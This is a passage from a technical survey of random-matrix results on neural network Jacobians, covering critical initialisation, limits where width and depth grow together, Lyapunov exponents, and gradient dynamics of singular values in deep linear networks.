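The theorem requires the weights to be jointly Gaussian with mean zero and equal variance, and different layers to be independent, so it does not cover trained networks just because their weights look uncorrelated. Training adjusts all layers to the same data, which makes them dependent, and it can add structure that pairwise correlations miss. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are independent vectors of random signs, and the matrix with entries $s\,u_iv_j/N$ is added to a layer's weights. Any two distinct entries of this matrix have zero correlation, and each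 entry is tiny, but the matrix has a singular value of exactly $s$, which can be arbitrarily large. The theorem excludes this matrix because its entries are not jointly Gaussian.

### When the variance never settles

The calculations for hard tanh and its relatives also simplify by assuming that $q^l$ reaches its fixed point quickly and stays there. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, examine the case where this assumption fails. For smooth bounded activation functions such as tanh and sine, they ask which initialisations let the similarity between two inputs persist to great depth.

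If the limiting variance $q^*$ is positive, the correlation between any two inputs converges with depth to a value that doesn't depend on how similar they were at the start. The only practical way to preserve that similarity is to initialize at the endpoint of the critical line, where $\sigma_b = 0$, $\sigma_w = 1/\phi'(0)$ and $q^* = 0$. The activation function must also have zero second derivative at the origin, as tanh and sine do. The variance then falls towards zero, but so slowly that the ratio of covariance to variance still reflects how similar the inputs were.

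The slow fall changes the Jacobian. Let $a = -\phi'''(0)/\phi'(0)$, which is 2 for tanh and 1 for sine. Expanding the recursions for small $q$ gives

$$q^{l+1} \approx q^l - a\,(q^l)^2, \qquad \chi_l \approx 1 - a\,q^l .$$

The first equation has the solution $q^l \approx 1/(al)$ for large $l$. Substituting it into the second gives $\chi_l \approx 1 - 1/l$. Each factor tends to one, so each layer on its own looks critical, but the product does not tend to one:

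$$\prod_{l=2}^{L}\left(1-\frac1l\right) = \frac1L .$$

The mean squared singular value of the end-to-end Jacobian falls in proportion to $1/L$, where $L$ is the depth. Dynamical isometry therefore fails in deep networks with orthogonal weights as well as Gaussian ones.

Combette and colleagues credit earlier work with this decay for a single input, and extend the result to pairs of inputs and to the spread of the spectrum. When the network has as many outputs as hidden neurons per layer, the relative variance is again a sum over layers. Each Gaussian weight matrix contributes one, and each orthogonal matrix contributes zero. The gates of layer $l$ contribute a term of order $1/l^2$, because their slopes approach one as the preactivation variance shrinks, and these terms have a finite sum. The standard deviation of the squared singular values, divided by their mean, therefore grows like $\sqrt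 L$ for Gaussian weights and levels off at a constant for orthogonal weights. The mean falls like $1/L$ in both cases, so the standard deviation itself falls like $1/\sqrt L$ for Gaussian weights and like $1/L$ for orthogonal weights.

This corrects the earlier picture only at the endpoint of the critical line. Elsewhere on the line, $q^*$ is positive, $q^l$ converges exponentially fast, and the mean squared singular value stays bounded away from zero. The tanh networks in the 2017 experiments had small positive bias variances, so they were not at the endpoint. The result does not apply to ReLU networks, because their $\chi_l$ is exactly one at every layer when $\sigma_w^2=2$.

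Even at the endpoint, the decay appears only after many layers when the inputs are small. If the variance starts at a small value $q^0$, the two approximate recursions give a mean squared singular value of about $1/(1+a\,q^0L)$. For a tanh network with $q^0 = 0.01$, this value falls by half in 50 layers and by 99% in 5,000. Scaling the inputs down as the network gets deeper can therefore still give near-isometry at a given depth, much as the 2018 paper scaled down $q^*$.

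Combette and colleagues point out that an activation function with a suitable non-zero second derivative can also keep the mean squared singular value from vanishing. But the correlations between inputs then collapse, so at infinite depth the network cannot avoid both the vanishing and the collapse.

Losing isometry need not make learning slow. In the lazy regime, the speed of learning depends on the neural tangent kernel, to which layer $l$ contributes its variance, about $1/(al)$, times the mean squared singular value of the Jacobian from layer $l$ to the output, about $l/L$. Every layer therefore contributes about $1/(aL)$, and the sum stays finite. For orthogonal weights, the kernel provably converges to a constant times the matrix of correlations between the network's outputs for different inputs. The network first learns the directions in which the data vary strongly, and the vanishing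 Jacobian does not slow this learning. This qualifies the link between isometry and speed in the 2017 experiments, although those networks were finite and trained with ordinary learning rates, so the lazy limit may not describe them.

The tests of the Jacobian results used sine networks at the endpoint, each a single random draw. At width 512 and depth 64, the Gaussian spectrum spread out with depth until its smallest values approached the limits of machine precision, while the orthogonal spectrum drifted downwards. At width 256 and depth 256, the mean squared singular value fell like $1/l$ for both kinds of weights, and the standard deviations followed the predicted $1/\sqrt l$ and $1/l$. The orthogonal network matched the predictions throughout, but the Gaussian network departed from them once the depth became comparable to the width.

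## Self-averaging before training when width and depth grow together

The results of the previous section hold as the width $N$ goes to infinity with the depth $L$ fixed. In that limit, averages over the neurons of a layer no longer depend on the random seed. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) proves this for fully connected networks with almost any activation function. The neurons of a layer are independent given the layer below, and the dependence they inherit from it is weak enough for a law of large numbers to hold.

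At finite width $N$, such an average still fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt N$. If the fluctuations of $L$ layers are roughly independent, they add up to about $\sqrt{L/N}$. The depth-to-width ratio $L/N$ therefore matters more than either number alone. By this estimate, a network with 100 layers of width 10,000 varies between seeds about as much as a single layer of width 100.

### One direction through a linear network

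Take a network without activation functions whose weights are Gaussian with variance $1/N$, and let $u$ be a fixed unit vector in input space. The end-to-end Jacobian $J$ stretches $u$ to length $\|Ju\|$. After one layer, the entries of $W^1u$ are $N$ independent Gaussians with variance $1/N$, so the squared length is $\chi^2_N/N$, where $\chi^2_N$ is a sum of $N$ squared standard Gaussians. The new direction is independent of the new length, and the next layer treats all directions alike. The squared length therefore gains an independent factor of the same kind at every layer:

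$$\log\|Ju\|^2 = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log\frac{\chi^2_{N,l}}{N}.$$

Each factor has the form $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $2/N$. Since $\log(1+\varepsilon)\approx\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2/2$, the logarithm of each factor has mean about $-1/N$ and variance about $2/N$. The logarithm of the product is the sum of $L$ such terms, so it has mean about $-L/N$ and variance about $2L/N$, and by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian when $L$ is large.

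At width 512 and depth 64, the log of the squared length has mean $-0.125$ and variance 0.25, and about two thirds of seeds give a squared length between 0.54 and 1.46. At width 100 and depth 1,000, the log has mean $-10$ and variance 20. The median squared length is 0.000045, and the middle two thirds of seeds range from $5\times10^{-7}$ to 0.004. The average squared length over seeds is exactly 1 at both sizes, because every factor has mean 1, but only about one seed in eighty gives a squared length of at least 1 in the deeper network.

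The squared length $\|Ju\|^2$ has relative variance $(1+2/N)^L-1$, which is close to $e^{2L/N}-1$. So it is self-averaging only if $L/N$ goes to zero. The relative variance is 0.28 for the first network and about $4\times10^8$ for the second.

If the width goes to infinity first, every factor becomes one and $\log\|Ju\|^2$ tends to 0. If the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width, the logarithm drifts to $-\infty$, but dividing it by $L$ gives a quantity that converges to the mean of a single term. If $L/N$ tends to a constant $c$, the logarithm converges to a Gaussian with mean $-c$ and variance $2c$, so it stays random however large the network becomes. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) makes this comparison. The paper gives the limit at fixed width as $+\infty$, but it should be $-\infty$ because the terms have negative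 mean.

A related result by Huang and Hanin (2026), in *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices*, indicates how many seeds are needed to estimate the average squared length. They study the normalised sum of $m$ independent Gaussian products. One step of their proof replaces the squared length under this sum with the average of the $m$ separate squared lengths, which is what one would compute from $m$ seeds. As $m$, $N$ and $L$ grow together, they find a transition at $\log m = L/N$. Above this threshold, many products contribute to the average, and it comes close to its expected value. If there are fewer products, a few unusually large ones dominate and the average falls below its expected value. For width 100 and depth 1,000, the threshold is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 seeds.

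### Gates and the ReLU constant

A ReLU network also has gates, which depend on the weights. Hanin and Nica handled this dependence with an exact symmetry. They assumed that the distribution of the weights and biases is symmetric about zero and gives no single value positive probability. Flipping the sign of every weight and bias that feeds one neuron then leaves the distribution of the network unchanged but opens a shut gate or shuts an open one. By randomising these signs, they proved that, at a single input and for any width and depth, the singular values of the Jacobian have exactly the same distribution as if every gate were an independent fair coin flip. This justifies, for one input, the coin-flip gates that Dadoun and colleagues assumed in their work on pruning.

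The theorem covers layers of different widths $n_1,\dots,n_L$, in which each neuron is open with probability $p$. The weights must be independent with a symmetric distribution and finite moments, and their variance must be $1/p$ divided by the number of inputs to the layer. Up to a constant factor for unequal input and output widths,

$$\|Ju\|^2 \approx \exp\big(\mathcal N(-\tfrac12\beta,\ \beta)\big), \qquad \beta = \Big(\frac3p-1\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac1{n_i} + \frac{\mu_4-3}{p\,n_1}\sum_j u_j^4 .$$

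Here $\mathcal N(a,b)$ is a Gaussian variable with mean $a$ and variance $b$, and $\mu_4$ is the fourth moment of a weight rescaled to variance one.

The factor $3/p-1$ comes from a single layer. The squared length after the layer is an average over $N$ neurons of $\xi g^2/p$, where $\xi$ is one if the gate is open and zero otherwise, and $g$ is roughly a standard Gaussian. The square of $\xi g^2/p$ has mean $3/p$, because a standard Gaussian has fourth moment 3. Subtracting the squared mean, which is 1, gives a variance of $3/p-1$, and averaging divides this by $N$. Without gates, $p=1$ and the constant is 2, as before. For ReLU, $p=\tfrac12$ and the constant is 5, so a ReLU network fluctuates like a linear network two and a half times as deep. For ReLU, $\beta$ is 0.625 at width 512 and depth 64, and 50 at width 100 and depth 1,000.

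The fourth moment of the weights appears only for the first layer. This is because a non-Gaussian weight distribution matters when a vector has a few large entries, and the first random layer spreads the vector over all the neurons. Since $\beta$ includes a sum over $1/n_i$, one layer of width 10 adds as much to $\beta$ as a hundred layers of width 1,000.

The formula holds for the moments of $\|Ju\|^2$ as well as for its distribution. Each factor here is close to one, and the log-normal approximation gives the correct mean of $e^{-\beta/2+\beta/2}=1$, whereas it failed for averages in the network of width one. Hanin and Nica proved the moment formula by expanding the $k$-th power of $\|Ju\|^2$ into a sum over sets of $k$ paths through the network. In a given layer, two of the $k$ paths pass through the same neuron with probability about $k(k-1)/(2N)$, and each such meeting multiplies the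 contribution by about $3/p$. The $k$-th moment is therefore close to $e^{\beta k(k-1)/2}$. For the distribution, their general error bound falls only like $N^{-1/5}$ when $L/N$ is fixed, though the true error may be much smaller.

### Averaging over all directions

One fixed direction is a small part of the Jacobian, and one might expect the mean squared singular value $m_1$, which averages $\|Ju\|^2$ over all directions, to fluctuate much less. For a square linear network the answer follows from two averages. Let $A$ be the matrix $JJ^\top$ for the first $l$ layers, and let

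$$a_l = \frac{\mathbb E\,(\operatorname{tr}A)^2}{N^2}, \qquad b_l = \frac{\mathbb E\operatorname{tr}A^2}{N^2}.$$

Adding a Gaussian layer and averaging over its weights gives

$$a_{l+1} = a_l + \frac2N\,b_l, \qquad b_{l+1} = \Big(1+\frac1N\Big)b_l + \frac1N\,a_l ,$$

starting from $a_0=1$ and $b_0=1/N$. Since $m_1$ has mean 1, its relative variance is $a_L-1$. When $L/N$ tends to $c$, the recursion gives

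$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(m_1)}{(\mathbb E\,m_1)^2} \to \frac{e^{2c}+2e^{-c}}{3}-1 ,$$

which is about $c^2$ for small $c$.

At width 512 and depth 64, $m_1$ varies between seeds by about 13%, compared with 53% for a single direction. If the 512 directions fluctuated independently, averaging over them would reduce the variation to about 2%. Their fluctuations are correlated because a few large singular values contribute to nearly all of them. At $L/N = 10$, the relative variance of $m_1$ exceeds $10^8$, so even this average over the whole spectrum doesn't describe a typical network. This is consistent with the previous section, where $m_1$ was deterministic because $L/N$ went to zero.

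### Infinite depth at a fixed width

When the depth grows at a fixed width, logarithms divided by depth settle down. The multiplicative ergodic theorem, which goes back to Furstenberg and Kesten in 1960 and Oseledets in 1968, concerns products of independent random matrices with the same distribution. Under mild conditions, $\frac1L\log\sigma_i$ converges with probability one to a Lyapunov exponent $\mu_i$ that is the same for every seed. The theorem does not give the values of the exponents, which are usually hard to compute. For real Gaussian matrices, Newman (1986), in *The distribution of Lyapunov exponents*, found them exactly. With variance $1/N$,

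$$\mu_i = \frac12\left[\log\frac2N + \psi\!\left(\frac{N-i+1}{2}\right)\right] \approx \frac12\log\frac{N-i+1}{N},$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The approximation is good when $N-i+1$ is large.

Newman's formula follows from how the layers change volumes. The product $\sigma_1\cdots\sigma_k$ is the largest factor by which $J$ can multiply a $k$-dimensional volume. One Gaussian layer turns $k$ perpendicular unit vectors into $k$ independent Gaussian vectors, and the volume these span is a product of $k$ lengths: the first vector's length, the length of the second vector's component perpendicular to the first, and so on. The squares of these lengths are independent and distributed as $\chi^2_N/N$, $\chi^2_{N-1}/N$, ..., $\chi^2_{N-k+1}/N$. The logarithm of the volume is thus a sum over layers of independent terms, and its growth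 rate per layer is the sum of the first $k$ exponents in the formula.

This argument concerns one starting set of vectors, while the product of singular values is a maximum over all such sets. The difference between the two depends on how well the chosen vectors line up with the leading singular directions. At a fixed width, it does not grow with $L$, so it disappears after division by $L$. Subtracting the rate for $k-1$ vectors from the rate for $k$ gives $\mu_k$.

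The exponents concentrate while the singular values do not, for the same reason as in the network of width one. To leading order,

$$\log\sigma_i \approx L\mu_i + \sqrt{L}\,s_i\,g_i, \qquad s_i^2 = \frac14\,\psi'\!\left(\frac{N-i+1}{2}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2(N-i+1)},$$

with $g_i$ a standard Gaussian. Dividing by $L$ shrinks the random term to $s_ig_i/\sqrt L$. Exponentiating instead multiplies the singular value by $e^{\sqrt L\,s_ig_i}$, and the spread of this factor grows without bound.

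With $N=2$ the exponents are $-0.289$ and $-0.982$. Their difference is exactly $\log 2$, so the ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ grows like $2^L$. After 100 layers, the standard deviation of $\frac1L\log\sigma_1$ is 0.064, which corresponds to a factor of about 600 in either direction for $\sigma_1$ itself. After 10,000 layers, the standard deviation is only 0.0064, but the factor is about $10^{28}$.

Hanin and Paouris (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products*, worked out how deep a network must be for this description to hold when the width is also large. Neighbouring exponents at the top of the spectrum differ by about $1/(2N)$, so the two largest singular values take on the order of $N$ layers to separate. They proved that the leading exponents are close to independent Gaussians once $L$ exceeds $N$ by certain logarithmic factors, and they expect that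 $L$ much larger than $N$ is enough. For all $N$ exponents at once, their proof requires $L$ to exceed $N^{9/2}$, up to logarithms. Some approximations in their introduction are off by a factor of two, so the values here follow from the exact formulas.

If all the gates in a layer happen to shut, the Jacobian is zero from that layer on, so gates need extra care in this limit. Haas and colleagues obtain Lyapunov exponents for gated products by excluding such layers, a result discussed in a later section.

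### The whole spectrum when both grow

For large matrices, Newman's exponents make $e^{2\mu_i}$ close to $(N-i+1)/N$, so the values $\sigma_i^{2/L}$ spread out evenly between 0 and 1. The density of $\sigma_i^{1/L}$ is then $2s$ on the same interval, and its graph is a triangle. Isopi and Newman (1992), in *The Triangle Law for Lyapunov Exponents of Large Random Matrices*, proved this triangle law for non-Gaussian entries too, taking depth to infinity first and width second. Kargin and Tucci later used free probability to obtain the same law with the limits in the opposite order.

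Hanin and Paouris showed that, for Gaussian matrices, the distribution of the $\sigma_i^{2/L}$ converges to the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ when $N$ and $L$ both go to infinity, at any relative rate, so the order of the limits does not matter. The cumulative distribution is within $\epsilon$ of the uniform one with high probability if $L$ is larger than a constant times $1/\epsilon^2$ and $N$ is larger than a constant times $\log(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon$.

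They use eigenvalues to give an intuitive reason for the uniform law. For any fixed $L$, if one takes the $L$-th roots of the absolute values of a large Gaussian product's eigenvalues and keeps their angles, the resulting points fill the unit disc evenly, so their squared distances from the centre are uniform on $[0,1]$. For large $L$ at a fixed width, the $L$-th roots of the singular values match those of the absolute eigenvalues. Combining these two results is heuristic because they hold in different limits.

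The singular values can fluctuate widely and still follow this deterministic law, because raising them to the power $2/L$ shrinks the fluctuations. At width 100 and depth 1,000, one standard deviation of $\sigma_1$ is a factor of about 9.5, which becomes a factor of 1.0045 after raising to that power. The edges in the previous section shrink in the same way. For linear Gaussian networks, the largest squared singular value was 28.5 at ten layers and 273 at a hundred, and the $L$-th roots are 1.40 and 1.06. The law therefore gives the typical growth rate of each part of the spectrum but does not determine the size of an actual error signal.

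Hanin and Jiang (2025), in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices*, extended the result to independent, possibly non-Gaussian entries with mean zero, the right variance, a finite fourth moment and a bounded density. At a fixed width the exponents depend on the distribution of the entries, and this dependence fades only as the width grows. Requiring a density is unusual in random matrix theory, but it is necessary here because of the great depth. If a weight can take some exact value with positive probability, a layer with all its entries equal, and therefore rank one, will eventually appear among exponentially many layers. Hanin and Jiang also had to prove that the leading singular vectors do not concentrate near any fixed subspace, because general matrices lack the rotational invariance of Gaussian ones. Neither theorem covers ReLU gates, which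 set whole rows of a layer to zero.

On a finer scale the ratio $L/N$ matters again. Akemann, Burda and Kieburg (2018), in *From Integrable to Chaotic Systems*, compared the random spread of each finite-depth exponent with its distance to the next one. They worked with complex Gaussian matrices, for which exact formulas are available. Counting from the smallest singular value, the $j$-th exponent has a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt{jL})$ and a gap of about $1/(2j)$ to its neighbour. The ratio of spread to gap is therefore

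$$\frac{1/(2\sqrt{jL})}{1/(2j)} = \sqrt{\frac jL}.$$

If $L$ is much larger than $N$, this ratio is small throughout the spectrum, and each exponent has its own nearly deterministic value. If $L$ is much smaller than $N$, most exponents fluctuate over overlapping ranges and repel one another, with the same local statistics as the eigenvalues of a single large random matrix. When the two grow in proportion, the statistics lie between these cases and depend on $N/L$. Akemann and colleagues identified them with the statistics of Dyson Brownian motion, a model of particles that move randomly and repel each other. The particles start evenly spaced, and $N/L$ corresponds to time.

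At width 512 and depth 64, the ratio of spread to gap falls from about 2.8 at the top of the spectrum to one at roughly the 64th smallest singular value, so one network can have both kinds of statistics. At width 100 and depth 1,000, the ratio is at most 0.32, so the exponents are well separated.

Akemann and colleagues also simulated products of 250 matrices of width 30, drawn from three models: complex Gaussian matrices, matrices with a few discrete values, and matrices with correlations between successive factors. All three matched the predicted density in the middle of the spectrum to within a statistical error of about 10%. This suggests that the prediction may hold for other kinds of weights, but neural network weights are real, and the exact formulas for complex matrices do not carry over. According to Huang and Hanin, the precise behaviour of the largest singular value of real Gaussian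 products at a fixed ratio $L/N$ is still unknown. With high probability, however, $\log\sigma_1$ exceeds $\log\|Ju\|$ for the fixed direction $u$ by no more than about $\frac12\log N$ plus a constant, so $\|Ju\|$ is enough to find the growth rate of $\sigma_1$ per layer when $L$ is much larger than $\log N$.

### Several inputs and the free log-normal law

Between one direction and the full matrix lies the case of $m$ inputs. Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit*, study the feature covariance of a linear Gaussian network at initialisation. If $h_l$ is the $N\times m$ matrix whose columns are the features of the $m$ inputs at layer $l$, the feature covariance is

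$$\Phi_l = \frac1N\,h_l^\top h_l .$$

The diagonal entries of the $m\times m$ matrix $\Phi_L$ are the mean squared features of each input, and the off-diagonal entries measure how similar two inputs have become. In a linear network, this matrix is closely related to the Jacobian $J$. If the inputs are perpendicular and suitably scaled, its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $J$ restricted to the space that the inputs span.

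To get the next layer's covariance, one places a fresh random matrix between two copies of the current covariance's square root:

$$\Phi_{l+1} = \Phi_l^{1/2}\Big(\frac1N z_l^\top z_l\Big)\Phi_l^{1/2},$$

where $z_l$ is an $N\times m$ matrix of fresh standard Gaussians. With $m$ fixed and $N$ large, the bracket is the identity plus a random matrix of size about $1/\sqrt N$. About $N$ such steps add up to a change of order one. Measuring depth by $t=l/N$ and letting width and depth grow in proportion turns the steps into a continuous random motion,

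$$d\Phi_t = \Phi_t^{1/2}\,dM_t\,\Phi_t^{1/2}.$$

The entries of the symmetric matrix $M_t$ are Brownian motions, so the feature covariance of a fixed number of inputs stays random as width and depth go to infinity. For $m=1$, the equation recovers the log-Gaussian norm, whose logarithm has mean $-t$ and variance $2t$.

The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\Phi_t$ follow an equation of their own:

$$d\lambda_i = \sqrt2\,\lambda_i\,dB_i + \sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\,dt .$$

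The first term multiplies each eigenvalue by independent random factors. The second pushes the larger eigenvalue in every pair up and the smaller one down, more strongly the closer they are. Li and colleagues call this process geometric Dyson Brownian motion because the random changes are proportional to the eigenvalues.

If $\Phi_0$ is the identity, $\log\det\Phi_t$ is Gaussian with mean $-m(m+1)t/2$ and variance $2mt$, so the average logarithm of the $m$ eigenvalues has mean $-(m+1)t/2$ and variance $2t/m$. Increasing the number of inputs $m$ makes this average more negative and less random. At width 512 and depth 64, $t=0.125$, and going from one input to eight lowers the mean from $-0.125$ to $-0.56$ and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.18.

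To keep the mean from running away, Li and colleagues send $m$ to infinity while holding $\tau = mt$ fixed, so that $\tau$ stands for $Lm/N$. The distribution of the eigenvalues then becomes deterministic. If the covariance starts as the identity, the limit is the free log-normal law, the counterpart for free random matrices of a product of many independent factors close to one. It has mean 1 and variance $\tau$. The variance agrees with the addition rule of the previous section, since each layer contributes a relative variance of $m/N$ and there are $L$ layers. All the eigenvalues lie between

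$$e^{\tau w_-}\Big(1+\frac1{w_-}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad e^{\tau w_+}\Big(1+\frac1{w_+}\Big), \qquad w_\pm = \frac{-1\pm\sqrt{1+4/\tau}}{2}.$$

The interval runs from 0.50 to 1.80 for $\tau=0.1$ and from 0.076 to 4.86 for $\tau=1$. Li and colleagues plotted the law at $\tau=0.1$ beside a simulation with width 10,000, depth 5 and 200 inputs.

The theorem first takes width and depth to infinity at fixed $m$, then takes $m$ to infinity. It does not establish that the same law holds when all three grow at once, although the relation $Lm/N\to\tau$ suggests it does. It also covers only linear networks. The full square Jacobian is in a different regime, because having as many inputs as neurons ($m=N$) would make $\tau$ equal to $L$, which diverges with depth. This is why the spectrum of the square product needs the power $1/L$ to have a limit, and why that limit does not depend on $L/N$, whereas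 the free log-normal law depends on $Lm/N$.

### Residual branches and orthogonal weights

Skip connections with small branches remove most of the dependence on $L/N$. Consider a linear residual network in which each block computes $x+\frac{1}{\sqrt L}Wx$, with Gaussian weights of variance $1/N$. For a unit vector $u$,

$$\Big\|u+\frac{1}{\sqrt L}Wu\Big\|^2 = 1+\frac{2}{\sqrt L}\,u^\top Wu+\frac1L\|Wu\|^2 .$$

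The middle term has variance $4/(LN)$ and the last one is nearly constant, so over $L$ blocks the variance of $\log\|Ju\|^2$ is about $4/N$ at any large depth. For width 100 and depth 1,000 it is 0.04, compared with 20 for the plain network. Each residual block changes the vector only slightly, while each layer of the plain network replaces it with a completely new one.

*Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (Hayou and Yang, 2023) proves a corresponding result for ReLU branches scaled by $1/\sqrt L$. As the width $N$ and depth $L$ both go to infinity, each pre-activation becomes Gaussian, and the covariance between the pre-activations of two inputs converges to a deterministic value. The two limits commute in the sense that the result is the same whichever of $N$ and $L$ grows faster, and the error is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt N+1/\sqrt L$. Scaling the branches by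 a larger factor makes the pre-activations explode with depth, while a smaller factor leaves the covariance as it was at the input.

Hayou and Yang contrast this with plain ReLU networks. In 10,000 simulations at depth 500, the plain network's last-layer pre-activations were nearly Gaussian at width 10,000 but heavy-tailed at width 500. The residual network's pre-activations were close to Gaussian at width and depth 500. Depth had little effect in the residual network. In very wide residual networks with $L$ blocks and inputs scaled to unit variance, the final variance is $(1+\frac{1}{2L})^L$, which is 1.61 at five blocks and tends to 1.65 as $L$ grows.

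Even in plain networks, some statistics have the same limit whether width goes to infinity before depth or in proportion to it. For example, the correlation between two inputs tends to one in a deep ReLU network in both cases. With the activation function $z+\phi(z)/\sqrt L$, where $\phi$ is the ReLU and $L$ is the depth, the correlation stays below one, but it is random in the proportional limit and deterministic when width goes to infinity first.

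The commuting theorem covers pre-activations and their covariance, not the spectrum of the Jacobian, although the calculation above suggests a similar result for a fixed direction. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) extends the theorem to more general branch scalings, but only for the covariance at initialisation. The paper notes that this implies nothing about other functions of the network. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) treats the network's output during training, which a later section covers.

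Orthogonal weights reduce fluctuations in another way, by preserving the length of every vector. In a linear network, this gives $\|Ju\|=1$ for every seed. With gates, some randomness remains because an orthogonal layer sends $u$ to a uniformly random direction and the gates then keep a random subset of the resulting coordinates. Repeating the one-layer calculation gives a relative variance of $3(1-p)/(pN)$, compared with $(3/p-1)/N$ for Gaussian weights. The difference is $2/N$ for every $p$, which is the relative variance that a linear Gaussian layer contributes on its own.

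For ReLU, this lowers the constant only from 5 to 3. The reduction is much larger for activation functions whose slopes are close to one, because $p$ is then close to one and the gates contribute almost nothing. Consistent with this, Combette and colleagues find that orthogonal weights suppress the leading fluctuations of order $L/N$ for smooth functions such as tanh and sine at the endpoint of the critical line.

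### The limits side by side

The table covers networks before training, with Gaussian weights and no activation function unless noted. The constant $c$ is the limit of $L/N$.

| Limit | Statistic | Random or deterministic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N\to\infty$, $L$ fixed | Averages over the neurons of a layer, general activation | Deterministic | Hanin |
| $L\to\infty$, $N$ fixed | $\frac1L\log\sigma_i$ | Deterministic | Newman |
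| $L\to\infty$, then $N\to\infty$ | Distribution of $\sigma_i^{1/L}$ | Deterministic, triangle law | Isopi and Newman |
| $L$ much larger than $N$ | Leading $\sigma_i$ | Random, nearly log-normal | Hanin and Paouris |
| $L/N\to c$ | $\log\lVert Ju\rVert^2$ for a fixed $u$ | Random, variance $2c$ (ReLU: $5c$) | Hanin and Nica |
| $L/N\to c$ | Mean squared singular value $m_1$ | Random, relative variance $\frac13(e^{2c}+2e^{-c})-1$ | Recursion above |
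| $N,L\to\infty$ at any rate | Distribution of $\sigma_i^{2/L}$ | Deterministic, uniform on $[0,1]$ | Hanin and Paouris; Hanin and Jiang |
| $L/N\to c$ | Positions of neighbouring exponents, complex weights | Random, law depends on $c$ | Akemann and colleagues |
| $L/N\to c$, $m$ inputs fixed | Feature covariance | Random diffusion | Li and colleagues |
| The same, then $m\to\infty$ with $Lm/N$ held at $\tau$ | Spectrum of the feature covariance | Deterministic, free log-normal | Li and colleagues |
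| $N,L\to\infty$ at any rate, ReLU branches scaled by $1/\sqrt L$ | Covariance of pre-activations | Deterministic | Hayou and Yang |

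## How gradient descent moves singular values in deep linear networks

The random-matrix results above assume independent weights, but training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other. Linear networks are the main case where we can still track the spectrum exactly. They have no activation functions, so the end-to-end Jacobian is $J = W^L\cdots W^1$ at every input, and $J$ is also the linear map that the network computes. Although a deep linear network can represent only linear maps, its training is nonlinear because the gradient for each layer contains the product of all the other layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these training dynamics for a special class of starting weights.

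### The law for balanced weights

Let the loss $\ell(J)$ depend on the weights only through $J$, and let $G$ be the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the entries of $J$. For layer $l$, let $A_l$ be the product of the weight matrices above it and $B_l$ the product of those below it, so that $J = A_l W^l B_l$. Gradient flow is then

$$\dot W^l = -A_l^\top\, G\, B_l^\top .$$

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived a law for the singular values from these equations. They assumed balanced weights, which means that every pair of neighbouring layers starts with

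$$(W^{l+1})^\top W^{l+1} = W^l (W^l)^\top .$$

The derivation has four steps.

1. Gradient flow preserves balance. Multiplying the equation for layer $l$ on the right by $(W^l)^\top$ gives the same matrix as multiplying the equation for layer $l+1$ on the left by $(W^{l+1})^\top$. Both sides of the balance condition therefore change at the same rate.
2. Balance aligns the layers. Neighbouring layers have the same singular values, and the output directions of one are the input directions of the next. If $J$ has a singular value $s$, each layer has the singular value $s^{1/L}$. It follows that $A_lA_l^\top = (JJ^\top)^{(L-l)/L}$ and $B_l^\top B_l = (J^\top J)^{(l-1)/L}$.
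3. By the product rule, $\dot J = \sum_l A_l \dot W^l B_l = -\sum_l (JJ^\top)^{(L-l)/L}\, G\, (J^\top J)^{(l-1)/L}$.
4. A singular value changes at the rate $\dot s_k = u_k^\top \dot J v_k$, because $u_k$ and $v_k$ are unit vectors and can only turn. The two matrix powers contribute $s_k^{2(L-l)/L}$ and $s_k^{2(l-1)/L}$. Their product is $s_k^{2-2/L}$ for every $l$, so all $L$ terms are equal.

The result is

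$$\dot s_k = L\; s_k^{\,2-2/L}\,\big(-u_k^\top G\, v_k\big).$$

The factor $L$ is the number of layers. The power of $s_k$ comes from the other $L-1$ layers, which scale both the gradient that reaches a layer and the effect of that layer's change on $J$. The last factor is the rate at which the loss falls as $s_k$ increases.

Depth thus makes large singular values grow faster relative to small ones. Suppose the slope is the same along two modes (pairs of singular vectors) with singular values 0.1 and 0.01. With one layer, both grow at the same speed. The larger grows 10 times as fast as the smaller with two layers, 22 times as fast with three and 63 times as fast with ten. With two layers, each grows in proportion to its size, so the ratio between them stays at ten. With three or more layers, the ratio increases.

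Arora and colleagues work out a case where the slopes differ, in which the network is trained to fit a single number, a weighted sum of the entries of $J$. Suppose the weighting matrix has singular values 1 and 0.5, the singular vectors of $J$ match it, and both singular values of $J$ start at 0.001. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached 0.50 with one layer, 0.032 with two and 0.006 with three. With three layers, the second stays below 0.008 however large the first becomes.

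Arora and colleagues also ran gradient descent on matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix from some of its entries. With 2,000 observed entries of a $100\times100$ matrix of rank 5, extra depth made small singular values move more slowly and large ones faster, as the law predicts. When there were too few entries to recover the matrix by minimising the sum of its singular values, gradient descent reached a lower effective rank but a larger sum than the minimising solution, more so with three layers than with two. An earlier conjecture held that two-layer factorisations started near zero would instead find the solution with the smallest sum.

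The singular vectors also change, turning until they diagonalise $G$. Arora and colleagues proved that these vectors can be stationary only when they diagonalise $G$.

### A worked example with two layers

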